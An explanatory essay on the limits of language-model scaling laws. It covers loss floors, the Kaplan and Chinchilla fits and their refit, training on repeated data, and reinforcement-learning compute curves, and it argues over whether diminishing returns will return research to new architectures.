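# The limits of AI scaling laws and the return to new architectures

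## The argument and the terms it uses

In the study of large language models, a scaling law is a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of text it was trained on and the computing power used to train it. To find the formula, researchers train many small models, measure the error of each, fit a curve to the results and extend the curve to models that nobody has built yet. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) presented the first such laws to have a wide influence on work on language models, and AI companies have since used them to plan larger and larger training runs.

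Some AI forecasters argue that larger training runs will bring smaller and smaller improvements, until the improvements no longer justify their cost. They expect researchers to then return to searching for better designs, which occupied most of the field before 2020. The steps of this argument use technical terms that need explaining first.

### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are the pieces that a program called a tokenizer cuts text into. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word breaks into several. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Leiden", which becomes "Lei" and "den". Training on this task needs no human labels, because the text itself supplies the right answers. The network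 makes a prediction, and an algorithm then adjusts its internal numbers so that the actual next token would get a higher probability.

The score for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. The score is 0.69 for a probability of 50 percent, 4.6 for 1 percent, and 0 for 100 percent. The model's loss (in full, its cross-entropy loss) is the average of these scores over a large body of text, and lower is better. Researchers usually prefer to measure it on text kept out of training, so that memorized passages do not lower the figure.

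Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 2.08 has a perplexity of about 8, which means its predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Both numbers depend on the tokenizer and the test text, so two models can be compared fairly only if these match.

No model can bring the loss to zero on real text. Many names could follow "My sister is called", so even a perfect predictor could only assign each name the right probability. A scaling law represents this remaining uncertainty with a constant term, the floor, which papers call the irreducible loss. Any loss above the floor is reducible loss, which more scale can still remove.

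### Parameters, data and compute

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and large models have billions of them or more. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run takes, which is a count and not a speed. A simple rule connects the quantities. With $N$ for the number of parameters and $D$ for the number of training tokens, compute $C$ is approximately

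$$C \approx 6ND.$$

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

For Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained in 2022 to test its own scaling law, the rule gives $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations, based on 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. This is close to the budget of $5.76 \times 10^{23}$ that *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports. Chinchilla was designed to use the same budget as Gopher, an older DeepMind model with four times as many parameters and about a fifth as many training tokens. The same compute can therefore train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more text, and the first use of scaling laws was to find the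 best split before paying for the run.

For that purpose Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is the floor. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The coefficients $A$ and $B$ set how large each penalty is at a given scale, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how steeply it falls. The formula describes experimental results and was not derived from first principles. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) points out that it is still unclear why the loss falls in this way.

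### A power law on two kinds of axes

A quantity follows a power law when multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the quantity by another fixed factor. In an invented example, every tenfold increase in compute halves the reducible loss, which starts at 8 at one unit of compute. The formula is reducible loss $= 8 \times C^{-0.30}$, where $C$ is compute, 8 is the coefficient and 0.30 is the exponent. The table gives the total loss with no floor and with a floor of 2.

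| Compute (units) | Loss, no floor | Loss, floor of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Plotted on ordinary axes, the no-floor column falls steeply and then runs almost flat. On a chart ten centimetres wide, the first three points sit within a millimetre of the left edge. The first tenfold step uses 9 extra units of compute and lowers the loss by 4. The last step uses 9,000 extra units and lowers it by 0.5, so each extra unit reduces the loss, on average, by one eight-thousandth as much as in the first step.

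On logarithmic axes, every tenfold increase in compute has the same width and every halving of the loss has the same height. The same five points now lie on a straight line, and its steepness is the exponent. Papers on scaling nearly always draw their charts this way, which is convenient for fitting but easy to misread. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) cautions that a straight line on such a chart can look like steady progress when it represents severely diminishing returns.

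Without a floor, each tenfold step cuts the loss by the same 50 percent. With a floor of 2, the cuts are 40, 33, 25 and 17 percent, so the gains shrink even as percentages, and the line on logarithmic axes bends and levels out. Subtracting the floor from the loss makes the line straight again.

A better training method can also move the line. If it halved the coefficient from 8 to 4, training would reach any given reducible loss with a tenth of the compute, a tenfold efficiency gain at every scale. If it raised the exponent, the line would become steeper, and the efficiency gain would grow with the size of the run.

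The invented exponent is high. In the example, doubling the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.81, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95.

### Other ways to spend compute

Everything so far concerns pretraining, the first and most general training stage, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. The resulting model is fluent but not yet very useful as an assistant, so developers train it further. In some of this training, the model imitates good example answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward for doing it well. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, describes the basic procedure in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). The model takes perhaps thousands of steps towards solving a problem,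 and a grader then scores the solution. That score serves as the training signal for every step, so the model learns nothing until the attempt is over.

Developers can also use compute after training. Answer-time compute (called "inference-time" or "test-time" compute in the literature) is what a model uses while it works on a question, for instance by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it replies. Producing a token takes about $2N$ operations, because the model makes a prediction without updating its weights. A model of Chinchilla's size that wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning would therefore use about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations on one question. It would have to answer about 420 million such questions to use as much compute as its pretraining did.

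### What "architecture" covers

A network's architecture specifies which numbers the network combines and in what order. Four kinds of architecture come up in this debate.

A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so the network can't make full use of hardware built to do many calculations at once. Information from early in a long text also tends to fade.

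The transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in most language models, removes the running summary. Its central operation, attention, compares each token with the tokens before it and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one. It then uses those weights to blend information from the earlier tokens. During training, it can do this for all positions in a text in parallel. But each new token needs more comparisons as the text gets longer.

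A mixture of experts changes a different part of the network. Each of its layers contains many parallel sub-networks, the "experts", and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. The model can then have a very large number of parameters while using only a fraction of them at a time. (For such a model, the $N$ in $6ND$ is the number of parameters active per token.)

Hybrids combine attention and recurrent layers in one network, usually to reduce the computation needed to process long texts. A hybrid can also be a mixture of experts, because the two designs change different parts of the network.

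Strictly, the term "architecture" does not cover the training data, the training objective or the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. People who expect a return to "new architectures" often mean changes to these too, so the argument below uses the phrase "architectures and ideas".

### The six premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Gains from larger pretraining runs shrink toward a floor. Each further multiplication of parameters, data and compute removes less loss than the last one did, and no amount of scale takes the loss below the constant term.
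2. Other uses of compute level off too. A company that finds pretraining flattening can move its money to reinforcement learning or to longer reasoning, or train repeatedly on the same text, but each of these has a ceiling of its own.
3. Smaller gains in loss mean smaller gains in ability. Loss measures the prediction of text, and customers pay for finished tasks. The premise is that when the loss barely moves, the range of tasks that a model can do barely moves either.
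4. Cost will therefore overtake return. Each improvement takes a multiple of the previous budget, so there is some size of training run, the economic limit, beyond which the added cost exceeds the added revenue.
5. New architectures and ideas can move the curve, and people can find them without ever more compute. A better design leaves the floor where it is but shrinks the coefficient or raises the exponent, so that the same compute removes more of the reducible loss, and the search for it does not itself require the giant training runs that have become too expensive.
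6. Researchers and funders will therefore turn to them.

The first premise goes back to *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, posted on the web forum LessWrong in 2022. The note observed that the Chinchilla law has a large constant term, while the law of Kaplan and colleagues has none. The last premise is close to what Sutskever told Patel in November 2025. He divided recent AI history into an age of research (2012 to 2020) and an age of scaling (2020 to 2025), and said the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Neither source contains the whole argument, and the LessWrong note does not discuss cost or architecture.

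The people just mentioned accept some of these premises and reject others. The LessWrong note describes a loss curve that flattens, but says it is unclear how loss translates into practical performance, which leaves the third premise open. Sutskever expects a return to research but does not expect scaling to stall. Three days after the interview appeared, he clarified that scaling up current methods would keep producing improvements, though "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary*, 2025). Forethought's essay is very pessimistic about how much extra compute improves loss, but allows that financial returns could still grow quickly, because a modest technical improvement might be worth a great deal of money. On that view, the first premise is true but the fourth may be false.

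The fifth premise makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. Suppose better architectures exist, but telling a good one from a bad one takes a training run near the largest size anyone can afford. Expensive compute would then also slow the search for new ideas, and the turn to research might not happen even if the first four premises were correct. The turn could also happen even if the fourth premise were false, because a design that halves the cost of a training run is useful even while larger runs are still worth their cost.

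## Diminishing returns and the floor of the loss curve

The first premise is that gains from larger pretraining runs shrink as the loss approaches a floor. People often call this "diminishing returns", but they use the phrase for three different patterns, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

### Three meanings of diminishing returns

Any power law has diminishing returns. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050, as long as each compute budget is divided well between model size and data. Every tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by about 11 percent, compared with 50 percent in the invented example. A company learns nothing new when its newest model follows this pattern, because its small models already did.

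Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, offer one explanation for this. They treat language as a long list of separate patterns, sorted from common to rare, in which the pattern at rank $k$ has a frequency proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. A model learns the common patterns first. Once it has learned the patterns up to rank $k$, its reducible loss is roughly the combined frequency of the rest, which shrinks as $k^{-(\alpha-1)}$. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, the model has to learn four times as many patterns to halve this loss. Rare patterns can't be the whole explanation, though. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small transformers on random walks through networks in which nothing followed a power law, and found that the loss still followed one.

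The phrase can also refer to the approach to a floor, which makes even the percentage cuts shrink.

The third use of "diminishing returns" is for results that are worse than the fitted law predicts. *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, a very short note on Gwern.net, argues that this is what the phrase really means. Such a shortfall would be informative, because it might mean that the training data had got worse, that something had gone wrong in training, or that the formula had never been right for models of that size.

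### A law with no floor and a law with a floor

The compute law of Kaplan and colleagues contains only an exponent and a constant:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

The constant $C_c$ is about $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ operations. The formula has no floor, so the loss would approach zero if compute grew without limit. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their data, which came from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. But they wrote that the trends "must eventually level off" because natural language is partly unpredictable.

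They also found that their own equations eventually contradict each other. In their recipe for efficient training, most extra compute goes into a larger model, and the number of training tokens, $D$, grows only as $C^{0.26}$. Under their separate law for models short of data, the loss falls as $D^{-0.095}$. With the data the recipe supplies, the loss can therefore fall only as about $C^{-0.03}$, slower than the $C^{-0.050}$ of the compute law. At a large enough compute budget, the compute law gives a loss lower than any model could reach with that much data.

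The two lines cross at about $9 \times 10^{23}$ operations, where a model with a trillion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, would reach a loss of 1.7. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that their law must break down at or before that point, and they conjectured that 1.7 might be a rough estimate of the unpredictability of text. They warned that the crossing could be ten times higher or lower.

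Hoffmann and colleagues soon replaced Kaplan's recipe. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so tokens grow roughly as $C^{0.5}$. At that rate, Kaplan's data law gives $C^{-0.048}$, which is almost parallel to the compute law, and the point where the two laws cross moves far beyond any realistic budget. The earlier estimate of where scaling breaks down therefore lost its basis. The simpler argument for a floor, that nobody can predict text perfectly, doesn't depend on the recipe.

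By then a floor had appeared in other media. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted a power law plus a constant to transformers that generated images, video and solutions to mathematics problems. The constant, or floor, was 3.12 per token for 8×8-pixel images, 2.20 for 32×32-pixel images and about 1.0 for video. Models with a billion parameters had almost reached the floor for the 8×8 images. They reported a law without a floor only for language, because even the largest language models of the time, they wrote, did not allow "a meaningful estimate for the entropy of natural language".

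Hoffmann and colleagues published an estimate for language two years later:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

To compare this with Kaplan's law, one needs the loss as a function of compute alone. For a fixed budget $C = 6ND$, the best split is the one at which moving a little compute from parameters to data no longer helps. This happens when $\alpha A N^{-\alpha} = \beta B D^{-\beta}$. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

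$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)},$$

and both penalties then fall as $C^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma = \alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. For the Chinchilla exponents, $\gamma$ is about 0.155.

*A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, the LessWrong post from 2022, wrote both laws in this form. With $c$ for the base-10 logarithm of compute, they are

$$L_{\text{Kaplan}} = \frac{26.387}{10^{0.05c}}, \qquad L_{\text{Chinchilla}} = 1.69 + \frac{514.5}{10^{0.156c}} + \frac{560.2}{10^{0.1512c}}.$$

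(The two exponents in the Chinchilla formula should be equal and differ only through rounding.) The formulas give these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan law | Chinchilla law | Reducible loss in the Chinchilla law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.61 | 0.92 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.14 | 0.45 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 10^25 | 1.48 | 1.85 | 0.16 |
| 10^26 | 1.32 | 1.80 | 0.11 |
| 10^27 | 1.18 | 1.77 | 0.08 |
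| 10^28 | 1.05 | 1.74 | 0.05 |

From 10^19 to 10^22 operations, the two laws stay within about 2.5 percent of each other, partly because they have similar slopes on logarithmic axes. On those axes, the steepness of a curve with a floor is its exponent multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. At 10^20 operations that share is 35 percent, so the steepness is 35 percent of 0.155, or about 0.054, almost the same as Kaplan's 0.050. A researcher with only small training runs would see nearly the same straight line under either law.

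The Kaplan and Chinchilla curves separate at larger budgets. By 10^24 operations, the steepness of the Chinchilla curve has dropped to 0.018. The loss predicted by Kaplan's law drops below 1.69, the floor of the Chinchilla curve, at about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations, slightly more than the budget used to train Chinchilla, and keeps falling.

Whether a result counts as disappointing also depends on which law is used. If a model trained with 10^24 operations reached a loss of 1.91, that loss would be 15 percent higher than Kaplan's law predicts, and anyone using that law would say that scaling had started to fail. The Chinchilla law predicts a loss of 1.91 for the same model.

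There is some direct evidence of a bend. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate straight lines to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best results, and the lines gave different projections for larger budgets. A floor would produce such a bend, but other things could too, and the researchers left the question to future work.

### The compute needed to halve the reducible loss

Under the Chinchilla law, reducible loss is $K C^{-\gamma}$ for some coefficient $K$. Suppose that multiplying the compute by a factor $f$ halves it. Then

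$$K (fC)^{-\gamma} = \tfrac{1}{2} K C^{-\gamma}, \quad \text{so} \quad f = 2^{1/\gamma}.$$

For an exponent of 0.155, halving the reducible loss takes $f \approx 90$ times as much compute. This is consistent with the table, where the reducible loss falls from 0.22 at 10^24 operations to 0.11 at 10^26. Halving it again takes another factor of 90, or about 8,000 in total.

In Kaplan's law all of the loss is reducible, and halving it takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much compute. The law with the floor is steeper, so its reducible loss falls much faster as compute grows, but that loss is only part of the total.

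At 10^24 operations, the Chinchilla law predicts a perplexity of 6.8, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.8 equally likely tokens. A thousand times more compute would lower perplexity to 5.9, and according to the law, no amount of compute would lower it below 5.4.

### Where the floor comes from

Suppose a text can continue with either of two tokens, each equally likely. A perfect predictor gives each 50 percent and has a loss of 0.693 whichever one comes next. A slightly worse predictor, which gives them 60 and 40 percent, has an average loss of 0.714. Of that loss, 0.693 is the entropy of the next token, which no model can avoid. A better model can remove only the remaining 0.02, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which comes from the predictor's own error.

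Averaged over all positions in a dataset, the loss is also the entropy of the text plus the divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. Henighan and colleagues interpreted their fitted constants as estimates of this entropy, and Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted their constant of 1.69 the same way. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states explicitly that the floor depends only on the distribution of the task, so extra parameters and training data do not change it.

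The floor depends on the text, because some texts are more predictable than others. Barkeshli and colleagues measured this effect by training small transformers on real web text and on artificial text sampled from simpler models. The simplest of these models, a bigram model, picks each token based only on the one before it. The estimated floor was 5.40 for the bigram text, 4.04 for text from a one-layer transformer, 3.81 for text from a two-layer transformer and 3.18 for the real web text. Real text has more long-range structure than the artificial text, which makes the next token easier to predict.

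The tokenizer also affects the floor, because longer pieces of text leave more to predict in each piece. Henighan and colleagues saw a similar effect with images. They encoded the same images as 256 codes and as 1,024 codes, and the floor per code was about 4.0 with the coarse encoding and 3.1 with the fine one. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the constants in their law depend on vocabulary and tokenization and "do not have a fundamental meaning". Hoffmann and colleagues trained on different text, so the match between Kaplan's 1.7 and their 1.69 is probably at least partly luck.

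The floor also depends on how much earlier text the model can see. Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter, and concluded that extra context stopped helping after about 100 characters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) repeated the exercise with language models and found that, for many kinds of text, the uncertainty was still falling at 10,000 characters. Kaplan and colleagues gave most of their models 1,024 tokens of context, or very roughly 5,000 characters. A floor fitted to models with short contexts may therefore be too high for models that can read a whole book.

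Barkeshli and colleagues argue that the entropy of natural language can't be calculated. A coin's entropy follows from the probabilities of heads and tails, but no known process generates natural language, so there are no true probabilities to calculate it from. Researchers therefore have to estimate the floor from the losses of models that haven't reached it.

### How poorly the floor is known

The best-known estimate, by Hoffmann and colleagues, contained a mistake. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the same formula. They got a floor of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, instead of 1.69. The exponents changed from 0.34 and 0.28 to 0.35 and 0.37.

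The cause was that Hoffmann's team, while fitting the formula, had averaged the errors over their data points instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before it had found the best values. It also explains why the original paper gave such narrow error bars for the best split between parameters and data. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require over 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500. Hoffmann's team also rounded the fitted data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent for a typical dataset.

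There are good reasons to prefer the refit. It implies training a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods in Hoffmann's paper and with how the team trained Chinchilla. The original formula implies about 70. Reading losses from colours adds errors of around 0.01, too small to explain a difference of 0.12 in the floor.

The total loss is also weak evidence of where the floor is, because the two formulas predict similar totals with different floors. At 10^22 operations, both give a loss of 2.14, which is a floor of 1.69 plus 0.45 of reducible loss in the original formula and 1.82 plus 0.32 in the refit. At 10^24 operations, the totals are still close, at 1.91 and 1.96, but the reducible loss is 0.22 in the original and 0.14 in the refit. If the refit is right, there is less loss left to remove, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute instead of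 90, because the refit's compute exponent is higher, at 0.178.

The standard error of 0.03 assumes that the formula is correct, which is doubtful. Barkeshli and colleagues compared the Chinchilla formula with more flexible curve-fitting methods on the same 240 data points. On runs held out from the fit, the flexible methods had roughly half the squared error. The data exponent also seemed to vary with model size, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, although the formula treats it as constant.

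They then tested what happens when the floor is left out, using six models from Pythia, a public family of language models all trained on 300 billion tokens. Without the constant term, the fitted exponent fell to nearly half its value and the squared error of the fit was almost ten times as large, so a curve with a floor clearly fit the data better. But getting a straight line for the reducible loss requires what they call "an extremely accurate estimate of E", the floor, especially at the far end of the curve. At 10^26 operations, for example, the original Chinchilla law has a reducible loss of 0.11, which is smaller than the correction to its floor.

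Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, ran a more systematic test, comparing two designs for models that read both text and images. One processed images with a separate, pretrained network, and the other took in the raw image patches directly. The second design did worse in every run they measured, but its loss fell faster with compute. By extending both curves, they predicted that it would catch up at about $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, six times their largest budget.

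This prediction depends on the floor. The researchers assumed that both designs have the same floor, and called this "a structural assumption" that their experiments couldn't confirm. If a change of architecture could move the floor, the comparison would come out differently. To test how much the results depended on the floor's value, they varied it from 0.05 to 1.45 times the best-fitting value and refitted the rest of the law each time.

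The design without the separate image network had the steeper curve for tasks involving images at every setting, but the fitted numbers varied widely. For the other design, the exponent was 0.30 with the best-fitting floor and 0.144 with a floor close to zero. Changing the floor by just 10 percent moved the predicted catch-up point to anywhere between $4.8 \times 10^{21}$ and $9 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Chen and colleagues explain that the floor trades off strongly against the slope. If the assumed floor is too low, a flatter curve can compensate and fit the measured range almost as well.

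The form of the equation can matter even more than the numbers in it. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the losses of models trained on computer code. The Chinchilla formula gave a substantial floor, while the Farseer formula, which can level off at zero, gave one close to zero. The paper defends the low value by arguing that in any finite collection of text, a long enough passage occurs only once, so only one token ever follows it and nothing is left to guess. That is true of a model that has memorized the collection, but it doesn't show that new text is fully predictable, and the floor is supposed to describe the prediction of new text.

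### What finite experiments can say about the limit

Fitted laws are quite reliable close to the data. Chen and colleagues fitted their curves to their smaller budgets and predicted the losses at budgets 2.5 and 5 times larger, with errors of at most about 2 percent. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports successful predictions across a factor of ten from very small models.

Predictions get worse quickly as they extend further beyond the data. *Small-Scale Experiments* repeated the fitting with independent sets of 128 training runs each, on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart beyond it because the estimated floors varied widely between sets. The paper concludes that "the scaling law is there, but the statistical power is not", and that estimates of the floor become reliable only once the curve has begun to flatten. *Foundations of the Scaling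 Law* (2026) adds that errors in the floor are tied to errors in the slope and the coefficient, so they don't average out.

An error of 2 percent is large compared with the gains from scaling. On a loss of 1.8, it is about 0.04. Under the original Chinchilla law, going from 10^25 to 10^26 operations lowers the loss by about 0.05. A company whose new model missed its predicted loss by 2 percent couldn't easily tell whether scaling had stopped following the law or the prediction had been slightly off.

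The first premise's claim that gains shrink is therefore much safer than any claim about where they end, because it holds with or without a floor. Some floor above zero must exist, because text is partly unpredictable. Experiments can set an upper limit on the floor, since it can't be higher than the loss a model has already reached, but they can't set a lower limit in the same way, because a model that fails to improve may just be a bad model.

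*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates a floor of 0.317 in loss per byte of text, a measure that makes models with different tokenizers comparable. The plausible range was 0.260 to 0.352. The estimate came from several families of public models, most with under 15 billion parameters, tested on web pages collected in August 2026 to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them. When much larger models were tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a Chinese model with freely available weights, had a loss of 0.334. The floor can't be higher than a loss a model has already reached, so the range narrowed to 0.260 to 0.334.

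Only about 5 percent of DeepSeek's loss is still reducible at the best estimate of the floor. The share is 22 percent if the floor is at the bottom of its estimated range and zero if it is at the top.

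## Ceilings on repeated data, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

If only about 5 percent of a large model's loss is still reducible, a bigger pretraining run on fresh text might not be the best use of a company's compute. The company could instead train on the same text again, do more reinforcement learning, or let the model reason for longer before it answers. The second premise is that the gains from each of these also level off.

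### Why repeated text stops helping

The Chinchilla law assumes that the model reads every training token once. A second pass over the same text still helps, because one pass doesn't extract everything. After many passes, though, the model overfits, meaning that its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on new text stops falling and then rises. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "My sister is called Anna". On the first pass, the model learns that a name belongs there. By the twentieth, it has learned that this particular sentence ends in "Anna", and it gives every other name too little probability. Larger models overfit sooner because they have more capacity to memorize individual sentences.

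Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the effect in hundreds of models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, with up to 16 passes over the same text. They added a penalty for overfitting to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest version, the formula is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

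Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $P$ is a fitted constant. Each repeat shrinks the third term, because the model has seen more tokens in total, and adds to the fourth. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel:

$$(1+R)^{1+\beta} = \frac{\beta B\,U^{1-\beta}}{P N}$$

The best number of passes, $1+R$, therefore falls as the model grows. With $\beta$ near 0.3, doubling the number of parameters cuts it by a factor of about 1.7. A fuller version of the formula, in which each extra pass does more damage than the last, fits the data better.

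Lovelace and colleagues also trained the models that different scaling laws predict will be best. For 500 million unique tokens and $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, the Chinchilla law, which treats repeated text as new, predicts that the best model has 700 million parameters and makes 10 passes over the data. The new law predicts 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one.

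Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, built overfitting into a formula that also limits how bad the loss can get:

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\,\frac{h}{1+h}, \quad \text{where } h = a N^{-\alpha} + b\,T^{-\beta} + c\,N^{\gamma} U^{-\delta}$$

$L_0$ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, $U$ again counts unique tokens, and $T$ counts all tokens seen, including repeats. Unlimited training removes the middle term of $h$. As the model grows, the first term shrinks and the last increases, so their sum has a minimum at some model size. The lowest possible loss on a finite body of text is therefore higher than $E$, and beyond that model size the loss rises even with infinite compute. Bryant and Liu used smaller runs to predict the results of larger ones, and their formula had a lower error than older formulas in 16 of 18 tests.

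### Fixed text and unlimited compute

Both laws describe results under a given training method, and a better method can reduce the lowest achievable loss. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. They compared training recipes by the asymptotes of their scaling laws, which are the losses the recipes would approach as compute grew.

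The standard recipe of adding passes and parameters overfits, so it has no such asymptote. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of passes tuned for each. The recipe's best loss was 3.75.

Stronger regularization fixed this. Weight decay, a common form of it, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter then stays large only if the training text keeps supporting it, which frequent patterns do more reliably than one-off sentences. The usual strength is 0.1, but the best value for the largest models was about 30 times higher. With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes tuned for each size, the loss fell steadily as models grew:

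$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43 \qquad (N \text{ in billions})$$

By this formula, a model with 1.4 billion parameters is within 0.04 of the asymptote, so a larger model would gain very little.

Ensembling lowered the loss further. The researchers trained several models separately, each from a different random starting point and with the text in a different order, and averaged their predictions. This may help because each model learns some useful features that the others miss. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each achieved a loss below 3.43, the lowest that a single model could approach at any size.

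| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe, best result | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, unlimited number | 3.34 |
| Ensemble, unlimited number and size of models | 3.17 |

The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text, or slightly over a billion tokens, to reach a loss of 3.17. That figure relies on extrapolating to infinite compute. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, performed as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Running many models for every answer takes a lot of compute, but most of that can be avoided. The team trained a single 300-million-parameter model partly on text that an ensemble of eight had generated, and it kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement.

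These results seem to contradict Bryant and Liu's claim that the loss must eventually rise with model size. But Bryant and Liu fit their formula to one fixed training recipe at a time, while Kim and colleagues increased the weight decay as their models grew. Lovelace and colleagues similarly found that strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70 percent. The point at which repetition stops helping therefore depends partly on the training method.

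Even so, no recipe made repeated text a substitute for an unlimited supply of new text. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to each recipe's results. The exponents were all between 0.23 and 0.24, and the floors between 1.89 and 1.96. The better recipes mainly lowered the coefficient, equivalent to multiplying the amount of text by a constant.

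The time such a multiplier adds depends on how fast companies use up text. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, and reports that leading models use about 15 trillion. According to Kim and colleagues, pretraining compute grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3 percent. If parameters and tokens grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, fourfold growth in compute doubles the text a model needs each year. A model would then need the whole stock a little over four years after Caputo's figures, or around 2029. A fivefold multiplier would delay this by a bit more than two years.

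This date is rough because it assumes that compute keeps growing at that pace and that all 300 trillion tokens are worth training on. Good text could run out much earlier, and Caputo reports that several prominent researchers already blamed a shortage of it for disappointing pretraining runs in 2024. The multiplier is also uncertain, because the largest corpus in the experiments was about one ten-thousandth the size of those used to train leading models.

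### Reinforcement learning and its S-shaped curve

Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to grade the answers, so it can continue after fresh text runs out. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how its benefits grow with compute. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 similar problems kept out of training. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

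$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. (This $A$ and $B$ are unrelated to the coefficients in the Chinchilla law.) In the paper's longest run, $B$ was about 1.7. At that value, a model has made 2 percent of its total gain at a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 98 percent at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$, so any further compute can add only the last 2 percent.

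That run used a model with 8 billion parameters and took 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI processor working for an hour). The researchers fitted the curve to the first half and predicted a ceiling of 0.645. The second half followed the prediction, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

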